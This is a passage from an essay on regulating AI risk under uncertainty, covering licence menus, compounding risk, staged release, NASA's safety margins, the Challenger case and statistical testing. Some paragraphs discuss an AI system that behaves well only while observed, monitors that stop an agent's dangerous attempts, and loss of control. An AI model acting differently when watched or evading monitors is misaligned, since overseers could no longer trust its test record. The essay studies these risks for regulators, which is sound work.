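The limit on the average gives C's developer a reason to test, because C currently fails the limit and testing has a 97% chance of winning approval. Under a rule that requires only 95% confidence, C already passes, and testing would expose its developer to a 3% risk of losing permission. In general, a limit gives developers a reason to test only when their systems currently fail it, and more systems fail rules that are strict about ignorance. More systems also fail a rule that applies whenever danger can't be ruled out, but that rule lets developers add protection instead of testing. A developer with a cheap filter may therefore never find out whether it was necessary.

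The National Academies earthquake panel described a similar asymmetry. If new research raises the estimated hazard at a finished building above the legal limit, the owner has to pay for expensive strengthening, but a lower estimate brings only modest gains. The panel concluded that decisions should rest on the mean alone if nobody expects it to change much during the project's life, and should otherwise allow for possible changes. It thought that calculating those changes in full was too demanding to recommend. On the panel's reasoning, someone about to build a hospital's procedures around A or B should prefer A, because new evidence could greatly change B's average but not A's.

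A strict rule tempts developers to seek a clean result more than a correct one, because they cannot run their systems without passing. Suppose a test misses a dangerous system one time in five, and its errors are independent across runs. A developer that runs it five times and reports only the best result has a 67% chance of clearing a dangerous system. The regulator therefore needs to choose the test and see every result.

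### Licences with an entry fee

Singh and colleagues look for a way to make developers sort themselves. A developer usually knows more about its model than a regulator who sees only a limited sample of the model's outputs. In their scheme, the developer pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. The licence caps the developer's price according to how the model performs on the regulator's sample.

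The regulator designs the menu of licences to meet two conditions. A developer with a non-compliant model must not expect to earn more than the fee from any licence, and every developer with a compliant model must expect to earn more than the fee from at least one. Only developers with compliant models then expect a profit, so they enter and the others stay away.

In one of the paper's experiments, the fee is 15 and the most that any licence can pay is 250. The simplest licence with these values would pay 250 if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A developer with a bad model expects no profit as long as

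probability that a bad model passes ≤ fee / maximum payment = 15/250 = 6%

If bad models passed 10% of the time, their developers would pay a fee of 15 for an expected return of 25, so they would have an incentive to submit as many models as they could. An ordinary statistical test has a fixed error rate that isn't adjusted for this incentive.

The main theorem is that a suitable menu exists if and only if the non-compliant patterns of evidence form a closed, convex set, which is the mathematical definition of a credal set. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant, and "closed" means, roughly, that the set includes its own boundary. Convexity is needed because the expected income from a mixture is a weighted average of the incomes from its parts. If neither part can earn more than the fee, the mixture can't either, so even if the mixture were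 compliant, no menu could reward it.

A single limit on the frequency of harm meets this condition, because mixing two models that each reach or exceed 10⁻⁴ cannot produce a frequency below 10⁻⁴. Separate limits for different harms may not meet it. Suppose a regulator requires frequencies below 10⁻⁴ for data leaks and below 10⁻⁴ for financial losses. One model leaks data in 1.5×10⁻⁴ of its runs and never loses money, and another does the reverse. Each model breaks a limit, but a service that picks one of them at random for each run causes each harm in 7.5×10⁻⁵ of its runs and so meets both limits. The regulator could forbid all such mixtures, but this would shut out some developers whose models comply. It could instead limit the total of the two frequencies, which the mixture would not reduce.

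Singh and colleagues tried the scheme on two programs that classify birds in photographs as land birds or water birds. One program often relied on the background, such as water behind the bird, and the other did so less. The licence of the program that relied less on the background grew to the maximum of 250, while the other program's licence never recovered the fee of 15.

The theory assumes that developers maximise expected profit and know exactly how their own models behave. B's developer does not know exactly how B behaves. Suppose the regulator offers the pass-or-fail licence, with a test that B is certain to pass if the favoured theory is right and has a 6% chance of passing if the rival is. The developer's expected income is 0.99 × 250 + 0.01 × 15, or about 248, so it pays the fee of 15 and enters. It has no reason to investigate beforehand, because its expected income would still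 cover the fee if the rival theory were right.

The scheme still improves on a limit on the average in one respect, because B's developer depends on the regulator's test for its income and so cannot avoid it. But the scheme does not make the developer look for dangers that the test might miss. Singh and colleagues define compliance by the evidence a regulator can observe, so a model that behaves well in every situation the regulator samples counts as compliant, whatever it would do elsewhere. This is the same problem as Young's hidden switch. If a dangerous model and a safe one produce the same evidence, the regulator cannot use any licence to tell them apart and has to find a different kind of test.

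## Repeated use and many copies

Limiting the risk of each run doesn't limit the number of runs. Suppose that running one copy of an AI system for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world. If each month carries an independent 5% chance, the risk over five years is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. But the 5% may instead reflect uncertainty about whether the system is dangerous at all. If a dangerous system would destroy the world on its first day and a safe one never would, the total risk is 5% whether the system runs for a day or for five years, because surviving the first day would show that it is safe.

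*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concludes that once society is vulnerable to losing control of AI, "every deployment is a roll of the dice". The comparison fits if each month brings a new chance of disaster. But if the only uncertainty is whether the system is dangerous, the dice are rolled once, however long the system runs.

### Why some risks compound

The gap between 5% and 95% depends on whether the months are independent, not on whether the risk comes from chance or ignorance. Engineers who run large computer systems expect much of the risk from new hardware to come when they first switch it on. That risk comes from chance, but running the hardware for another year adds little to it.

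Risk from ignorance can also grow with repeated use. Suppose an AI system gives a harmful answer to 1% of all possible questions, and nobody knows which ones. This uncertainty is ignorance, because someone who understood the system completely could list those questions. A user who asks 100 unrelated questions has a 63% probability of getting at least one harmful answer, because each question is a nearly independent draw. If the system always gives the same answer to the same question, asking one question 100 times leaves the probability at 1%.

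New versions can also add risk. If a developer releases a new model every month and each has an independent 5% probability of being dangerous, the probability that at least one is dangerous over five years is again 95%. If all 60 models share one training method that makes either all of them dangerous or none, the probability stays at 5%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give a formula for a model that answers n queries, where query i has probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer:

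P(at least one harmful answer) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A developer who is unsure of these probabilities has to apply the formula under each theory of the model and then average the results. Averaging the probabilities before applying the formula repeats the mistake made with the two pumps, but here it overstates the risk.

### A thousand runs

Over 1,000 runs, System A's probability of causing at least one harm is 1 − (1 − 5×10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. System B's probability is 0.1% if the favoured theory is true and 98.2% if the rival is true, so its overall probability is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 98.2%, or about 1.1%. Compounding B's average per-run probability of 4.1×10⁻⁵ would instead give 4.0%.

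| Over 1,000 runs | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one harm | 4.9% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Figure from wrongly compounding the average | 4.9% | 4.0% | 26% |
| Expected number of harms | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Expected number if the rival theory is right | No rival theory | 4 | 10 |

A and B have nearly the same expected number of harms, but A is more than four times as likely to cause any. B probably causes none, but in its bad case it causes about four. A regulator who cares about the total number of harms can multiply the average risk per run by the number of runs, whether the uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance. The probability that any harm happens also depends on the kind of uncertainty, so a regulator who cares about that needs more than the average.

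Even A's 4.9% depends on its runs being independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026) warn in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that independence is at best an approximation for a driverless car's safety monitor, because successive decisions may be linked. If A's harms came in bursts of ten, with the same overall frequency, the probability of any harm in 1,000 runs would be about 0.5%.

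Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describe aircraft software in a similar way. With q for the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and f for its probability of failing on each flight if it has one,

P(no failure in n flights) = q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as flights accumulate. If engineers are 99% sure that the software is free of dangerous faults, the probability of no failure is at least 99% over any number of flights. Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aviation's rules for software development can support a safety target far too demanding to test directly.

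### Learning from clean runs

If B completes 1,000 runs without harm, the probability of its rival theory falls from 1% to about 0.02%, because 1,000 clean runs would have only a 1.8% chance if that theory were true. B's average harm probability falls from 4.1×10⁻⁵ to 1.7×10⁻⁶ per run, and the probability of harm in the next 1,000 runs is 0.12%. A's engineers already knew its harm probability, so they learn nothing from 1,000 clean runs, and the risk over the next 1,000 is still 4.9%. Relatively few clean runs can provide strong evidence against a harm rate as high as 1 in 250, but showing that the rate is as low as one in a million takes far more.

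In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave a version of this with airliners. If 90% of newly certified models had an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10% had a probability of 10⁻², a passenger on a new model would face a risk of about 10⁻³. Strigini added that safe operation under strict monitoring "will rightly reassure us". With these figures, 1,000 flights by a model without an accident would lower its risk per flight to about 1.5×10⁻⁷.

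### Limits on total exposure

A model that gives a harmful answer once in a million queries, and receives a million queries a day, will give one such answer a day on average. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use these figures in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to show why rare failures matter. The probability of at least one harmful answer on any given day is 63%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes the same point about one-in-a-billion failures, supposing that more than a billion people run AI agents continuously.

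Angell and colleagues also put 313 harmful requests to several small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A developer who tests each request once could badly underestimate the chance that someone will get a harmful answer when many people make the same request.

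A limit per run therefore needs a companion limit on total exposure. In aviation, the FAA's standard for catastrophic failures covers the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. For AI, a regulator might allow at most a 2% probability of any harm over a system's lifetime. A could then run about 400 times and B about 10,000 times, although their average risks per run are similar. B's risk from the rival theory reaches half the allowance within the first thousand or so runs, after which each further run adds very little. With a stricter allowance of 0.5%, A could run 100 times and B about 165 times, a much smaller difference.

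### Releasing a system in stages

B's developer plans a million runs, and the rival theory accounts for about 40 of the 41 expected harms. Suppose the developer runs B one task at a time and shuts it down for good if any of the first 3,000 runs causes harm. If the rival theory is right, the developer will almost certainly stop after one harm instead of reaching 4,000. The expected total falls from 41 to about 1, but if the favoured theory is right, there is a 0.3% chance of shutting B down. The same rule would have a 14% chance of shutting A down, and if A passed the trial, its remaining runs would be as dangerous as before.

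This works because all of B's runs depend on the same unknown and the developer can react between them. But if 3,000 copies of B start at once and the rival theory is right, they will cause about 12 harms before anyone can respond. A million copies would cause about 4,000.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose rolling out new types of system in this way, keeping early risk acceptable and using safe operation to justify expansion. Rushby and colleagues think certifiers of airliners already reason like this. A successful type of airliner may make 100 million to a billion flights, while flight tests before certification provide perhaps a thousand. The tests cannot support a prediction for the type's whole life, but they may support one for a small fleet over six months. If those months pass without a failure,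 the record supports a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, make an economic case for a similar rule. In their model, a firm learns about a new technology both by using it more widely and by waiting. Wider use is risky because the firm cannot scale the technology back, and waiting delays the benefits. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned privately or how much the firm disregards harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping scale and adjusting the cap as it learns. A firm with private bad news can still go more slowly than the cap allows. Koh and Sanguanmoo also note that some side effects appear only after enough time, so running a thousand copies for a day may reveal less than running one copy for a thousand days.

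The people exposed to the first stage bear its risk before there is any safety record. The developer must justify that stage with other evidence, because a clean result does not show that it was right to begin. That evidence may also be wrong, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) point out in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, citing the 737 MAX and Fukushima. Staging also requires somebody to act on bad news, and the FAA did not ground the MAX after its first crash.

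### When the first stage teaches too little

A rule that stops a system after its first harm is useless if that harm is permanent loss of control over AI, because there would be no later runs to cancel. Running a trial to learn about the danger would also mean accepting that danger. The relevant measure for such a harm is the probability that it ever happens. Over 1,000 runs, that probability is 1.1% for B and 4.9% for A. B's is lower because its bad case could produce only one catastrophe, not four, but both would still be far too high.

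Clean runs also mislead if a system behaves well only while people watch it. The 1% for B's rival theory could be split equally between a version in which B is dangerous everywhere and one in which it never causes harm under observation. After 1,000 clean runs under observation, the probability of the first version falls from 0.5% to about 0.01%, while the second stays at 0.5%. After ten million clean runs, the second version would be about 99% likely, because the favoured theory predicts around ten harms by then and the second version predicts none.

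In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found the same pattern without assuming any deception. They considered safety software for a nuclear plant, with a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Their assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated, so that successes tend to follow successes. On the most cautious reading of the assessor's beliefs, confidence that the software meets the target rises with the first clean tests but then falls towards zero. A very long clean record may mean that the tests were too easy or that the check on the results was missing failures, and running more of the same tests cannot settle which.

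### Harms that arrive together

Over a million runs without a stopping rule, A would very probably cause between 36 and 64 harms. B would cause either about one or about 4,000. B's expected total is lower, but some people would still hold it to a stricter limit because its harms would come all at once. The philosopher Stefansson points to a train accident at Kaprun, Austria, that killed 155 people in 2000 and led to two days of national mourning. Road accidents killed 552 people in Austria in 2010, but few would call those deaths a catastrophe.

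When organisations share an AI model, its errors can harm the same people repeatedly, as well as many people at once. If five banks each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants and their errors are independent, one good applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If the banks all use the same model in the same way, one in ten is. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) warns that applying elsewhere then gives far less protection than people would expect. Switching to another provider's model may not fully restore that protection, because *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

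The case against a stricter limit is that each victim loses as much whether or not others suffer at the same time. A regulator who chooses A over B to avoid a cluster accepts nine more expected harms per million runs. Avoiding clusters can also conflict with fairness, as Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one dies. If each instead faces an independent 50% risk, the expected number of deaths is still one and the arrangement is fairer, but there is a 25% chance that both die. A follow-up study, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked people to compare the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with small independent risks to everyone. Most showed an aversion to catastrophe, which here favours the certain single death.

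*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that Keeney's conflict depends on independent risks. If the two people toss a coin to decide who dies, their risks are equal and only one of them can die. Their risks may also be equal if both rely on the same AI system, but then they live or die together. Spreading people across systems that fail for different reasons can therefore prevent clusters of deaths without treating anyone less fairly.

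The best reason for a stricter limit is that clustered harms can do extra damage. A health service that can treat ten injuries a day may collapse if 4,000 arrive at once, and patients with other illnesses would then die too. A regulator should count that damage as part of the harm, as the Dutch nuclear limit in effect does for large accidents. How much stricter the limit should be depends on whether anyone can stop the harms partway through. If B's developer stops at the first harm in the trial, the bad case is usually one injury, so there is little reason to treat B more strictly than A. If a million copies start at once, nobody can step in after the first injury to prevent the other 3,999.

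## How much ignorance calculation and testing can remove

B's developer would have much less need to release B in stages if it knew which theory of B was right. Engineers have two main ways to find out such things before release. They can calculate the risk from what they know about a system, or run it many times and count the harms. Other industries have relied on both methods for decades, and their records show roughly how low a risk each can establish.

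### The Space Shuttle before and after Challenger

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in one of the booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, that estimates of the probability of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the very low ones. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

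The flight record could not settle the disagreement. All 24 flights before the accident had brought their crews home, but a run that long had a 79% chance of happening even if the engineers were right that 1 flight in 100 would fail. Officials still took past success as evidence of safety. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

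Better estimates were available. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and doubted that the technology of the time could achieve 1 in 1,000.

Feynman also estimated the risk from flaws that nobody had found yet, based on how often earlier ones had appeared. The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three times in the second. It seemed reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so one surprise in 250,000 seconds means 1 in 500 missions for each engine. NASA's managers claimed 1 in 100,000 for the engines, and engineers at the manufacturer claimed 1 in 10,000.

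NASA's later review, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), used 30 years of flights and an up-to-date risk assessment to estimate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at each stage of the programme. It estimated the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12, about eight times the engineers' figure and more than 8,000 times the managers'.

The reconstruction is also a model, and it may be somewhat pessimistic. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, NASA should have expected two or three losses in the first 25 flights, and it had one. But there would still have been a 27% chance of one loss or none, so the record doesn't contradict the estimate.

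*First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) cites a newspaper report that John Shannon, then the Shuttle programme's manager, said in an interview that "there was no way to know at the time". This is only partly true, because a 1983 study that drew on a database of past failures had put the risk at about 1 in 35, within a factor of three of the reconstructed figure. An estimate made the year before, based on engineering judgement, had been between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

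Hamlin also found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps, mostly after accidents exposed those causes. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the fuel tank, more debris hit the orbiter and the estimated risk rose by about 80%.

### NASA's margin for unknown risk

The nuclear regulator uses safety margins and layers of protection to cover what its calculations leave out. NASA's safety specialists proposed quantifying what calculations leave out. The second volume of NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2014) describes how to set safety thresholds and goals, and a margin to go with them.

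*The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) defines a threshold as the highest risk to the crew that NASA will tolerate when a new type of spacecraft starts flying. A goal is a lower risk that the programme must work towards as it gains experience. NASA intends both to apply to the spacecraft's actual risk, but analysts can calculate only the risk from accidents they have identified and understood. The margin is an allowance for the rest, which NASA calls "unknown and underappreciated" risk.

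Engineers knew about the hazards that caused both Shuttle losses, but thought the danger much smaller than it was. They knew before the loss of Challenger in 1986 that O-rings could fail at low temperatures, and before the loss of Columbia in 2003 that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter.

NASA's specialists size the margin as a multiple of the calculated risk. With T for the threshold and R for the ratio of unknown to known risk,

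highest calculated risk allowed = T / (1 + R)

If the threshold is 1 in 100 and engineers expect the unknown risk to be four times the calculated risk, the calculated risk can be at most 1 in 500. The spacecraft's builder has to show that the spacecraft meets this lower limit. The organisation above the builder chooses the margin and has to defend it, so the builder can't reduce the margin by being optimistic about what it has missed.

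The table condenses the guidelines from Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

| Unknown risk as a multiple of known risk | Kind of system | Main record behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
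| About 1 | New, but built on familiar technology, with little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | Delta rocket, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | New, with moderate time pressure and cost on a par with safety; or new technology under more pressure, but with safety first | Atlas rocket, first 75 flights; the Shuttle, had its later improvements been in place from the start |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least on a par with safety | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
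| Up to 9 | New technology, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, first 75 flights |

The Shuttle's reconstructed risk before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time, so the unknown part was about four times the known part. Rockets show a similar pattern. Among 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998, about 28% of early launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. For the vehicles the paper examined closely, the risk halved after roughly 40 flights because engineers fixed each flaw after it appeared.

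Nuclear power provides a third comparison. A 1975 American study estimated that a core would melt once every 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, three such accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) had occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one every 5,000, which is four times the estimated rate.

These figures are rough. With only three accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the reactor ratio runs from about 0.8 to 12. The 1975 study was also about American reactors, not Soviet ones. For most of the rockets, nobody had calculated a risk beforehand, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the "known" part from how failure rates changed over time. They note that other methods give significantly different results. The evidence supports a margin of several times the calculated risk for a new and complex machine, but it can't show whether four is a better figure than two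 or eight.

A frontier AI developer that is racing its rivals would belong in one of the last two rows. Suppose a regulator calculated the probability of harm for B and C from their favoured theories, then applied the largest margin. The margin would raise each probability tenfold, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, and both would easily pass the limit of 10⁻⁴. But including the rival theories raises the average probability to 41 times the favoured figure for B and 300 times for C.

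A fixed multiple works only if hidden risk is roughly in proportion to known risk. Benjamin and colleagues give a reason to expect this in spacecraft: good engineering often reduces both. After Columbia, for example, NASA began photographing the orbiter in space to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. But the systems in their record had known risks between about 1 in 10 and 1 in 20,000. Nobody has shown that a factor of five or ten is enough when the calculated risk is one in a million. The guidelines also exclude calculations known to leave out important sources of risk, as most estimates for AI do.

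### When the argument may be flawed

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is only the probability if the report's reasoning is sound. The reader wants the overall probability, which is

P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed)

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the second term is one in a million. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the second term. This sum has the same form as B's average, with "the argument is flawed" in place of the rival theory.

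A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, though most were slips in rounding or copying. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

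Ord and colleagues sort such errors into three groups. First, a calculation can contain a slip, such as the mismatch between metric and imperial units that led NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999. The usual division into parameter and model uncertainty doesn't cover these slips. Second, a model can leave out something important even when the theory behind it is right. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving lithium-7. Third, the theory itself can be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew about radioactive heating.

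Their main example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Before it opened, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. An influential 1999 analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk below 2×10⁻⁹ per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

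The safety case did have a flaw. In 2005, after the machine had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can observe only a universe in which their planet has survived. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a danger. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts easily miss flaws. It also suggests that P(harm if flawed) can be very small, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

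Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Even a one in a trillion chance that the reasoning behind such a figure is wrong would matter far more than the figure itself.

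Ord and colleagues asked what a person would have to believe to accept the collider's risk. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so the probability of disaster has to be below 1.5×10⁻⁷ to keep expected deaths below 1,000. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and wanted more analysis before the collider started.

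Doubt about an argument could lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but it is likely to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues argue that more work can still help, even though every argument might be flawed, because independent arguments can back one another up. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. Mangano's analysis used this approach. Its arguments were that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that any that lasted and shed their charge would either take longer than the Earth's lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

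Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known mechanism by which dropping a pencil could do so, so not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger decision with decisions about AI, adds that the worry about tiny probabilities doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities of disaster people claim for it are far from tiny.

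Ord and colleagues' own argument could also be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, and that readers should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, the overall probability is still about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times that figure.

How much a possible flaw in a safety argument matters depends on the limit. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, a system can meet a limit of 10⁻⁴ as long as the probability of harm given a flaw is below about 10%. To meet aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹, that probability would have to be below one in a million. Arguments about new AI systems are probably flawed more often than 1 time in 1,000. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, the probability of harm given a flaw has to be below 1 in 1,000 to meet even the looser limit. Engineers can't get either probability from the argument in doubt, so they need other evidence, and the obvious source is testing.

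### Thirty thousand clean runs

If a system causes harm with probability r per run, and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without harm is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that r is below 10⁻⁴, a tester needs enough clean runs that such a record would have at most a 5% chance if r were as high as 10⁻⁴:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 29,956

The number of clean runs needed to show that a system meets a limit is roughly three divided by the limit. A limit of 1 in 100 takes about 300 clean runs, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion clean hours, or 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop for about 340 years.

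A safe system can easily fail such a test. System A's harm probability is half the limit, but it would get through 30,000 runs without harm only 22% of the time. B would do so 97% of the time if its favoured theory is right, and almost never if the rival is. The tester could allow some harms but do more runs. To give A a 90% chance of passing and a system exactly at the limit only a 5% chance, the tester would need about 255,000 runs and would have to accept up to 17 harms. Nobody would cause that many serious harms on purpose, so they have to be simulated, and the simulation may differ from reality.

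Counting near misses can reduce the amount of testing needed. Feynman pointed out that if a rocket's probability of failure is not very small, its flights will show troubles and near failures before an accident happens. Suppose a monitor stops 99 of every 100 dangerous actions an AI agent attempts. To show that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, testers then only need to show that attempts occur in fewer than 1 in 100, which takes about 300 runs without an attempt. But somebody has to establish the monitor's 99 in 100 success rate separately, and it may not hold for the attempts that matter most.

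Littlewood and Strigini examined these limits in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if people have nothing to go on except a record of failure-free operation, they should give only about a 50% chance that the system will run for the same length of time again without failing. The arithmetic is simple for someone who starts out treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean runs,

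P(next n runs are also clean) = (n + 1) / (2n + 1)

which is close to one half for any large n. A thousand clean runs are therefore decent evidence about the next hundred and poor evidence about the next million.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including steady improvement during debugging, models of a system's structure and good engineering practice. They thought that combining these would support stronger claims, but not claims as strong as the most critical software needed. They concluded that engineers had no way at the time to show that complex software met such targets. Airliners with computerised controls have since built up an excellent record, so the software may well have been good enough, but nobody could have demonstrated that in advance.

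### Adding a reason for confidence

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have reviewed the design or have experience with similar systems, and so be fairly sure that the probability of harm is low. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how much people can conclude from such a belief if they assume the worst about everything it leaves open.

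Suppose an assessor is confident to degree 1 − x that the harm probability is no higher than y, and can say nothing more. In the worst case, the harm probability is exactly y if the assessor is right, and the system causes harm on every run if not. The average harm probability is then at most

(1 − x) × y + x

An assessor who is 99% sure that the harm probability is below 10⁻⁴ can therefore guarantee an average of only about 10⁻². Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt. To guarantee an average of 10⁻³, the assessor has to be 99.91% sure that the harm probability is below 10⁻⁴, a bound ten times stricter than the average. Few people could justify that much confidence from a design review.

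The bound is weak because it allows for a system that fails every time, which a short test would expose. The same worst-case reasoning gives a much lower bound after some clean runs. B's engineers are 99% sure that its harm probability is 10⁻⁶. If they knew nothing about the rival theory except that it has a 1% probability, the worst-case average would be about 1%, a hundred times the limit. After 40 clean runs, the worst case is a harm probability of about 1 in 40, low enough that a system would have a fair chance of completing all 40 runs without harm. The worst-case average falls to about 9×10⁻⁵, which is below the limit, so B passes.

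Someone who starts by treating all harm probabilities as equally likely would need about 10,000 clean runs to bring the average down to the same limit. A good argument and a short test can therefore together meet a limit that neither could meet alone, because the argument makes a high harm probability unlikely and the test removes most of the remaining chance that it is high.

This calculation depends on the engineers being right to be 99% sure of the favoured theory. If they are only 90% sure, they need about 400 clean runs, which is still manageable, so the method works even if they are a good deal too confident in the argument. An unrepresentative test is a far more serious problem, because all these calculations assume that the system behaves in tests as it does in use.

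### What carries over to AI

Aircraft engineers can reduce the need for huge tests by testing parts. Feynman described how they usually develop an engine from the bottom up, studying the materials, then testing bearings and other components, and assembling the whole engine only when they understand how each part fails. NASA instead designed and assembled the Shuttle's main engine all at once. When its turbine blades cracked, engineers had to run complete engines to look for the cause, which was slow and extremely expensive.

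AI models resemble the Shuttle engine in this respect. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain that developers adjust billions or trillions of numbers together until a model fits its training data, rather than assembling it from designed parts. Developers therefore have no blueprint from which to calculate how the model will fail. Touzet and colleagues also doubt that observing a model in a laboratory can give certainty about how it will behave elsewhere.

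AI developers therefore rely on tests more heavily than aircraft makers do, although they have less reason to trust them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the written safety arguments proposed by AI researchers for relying on tests in this way. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and flight tests are only one part of the evidence. The proposals for AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe because testers could not find anything wrong with it. Developers who can't rule out a danger face the same difficulty, since a failure to find something is strong evidence only if the search was thorough.

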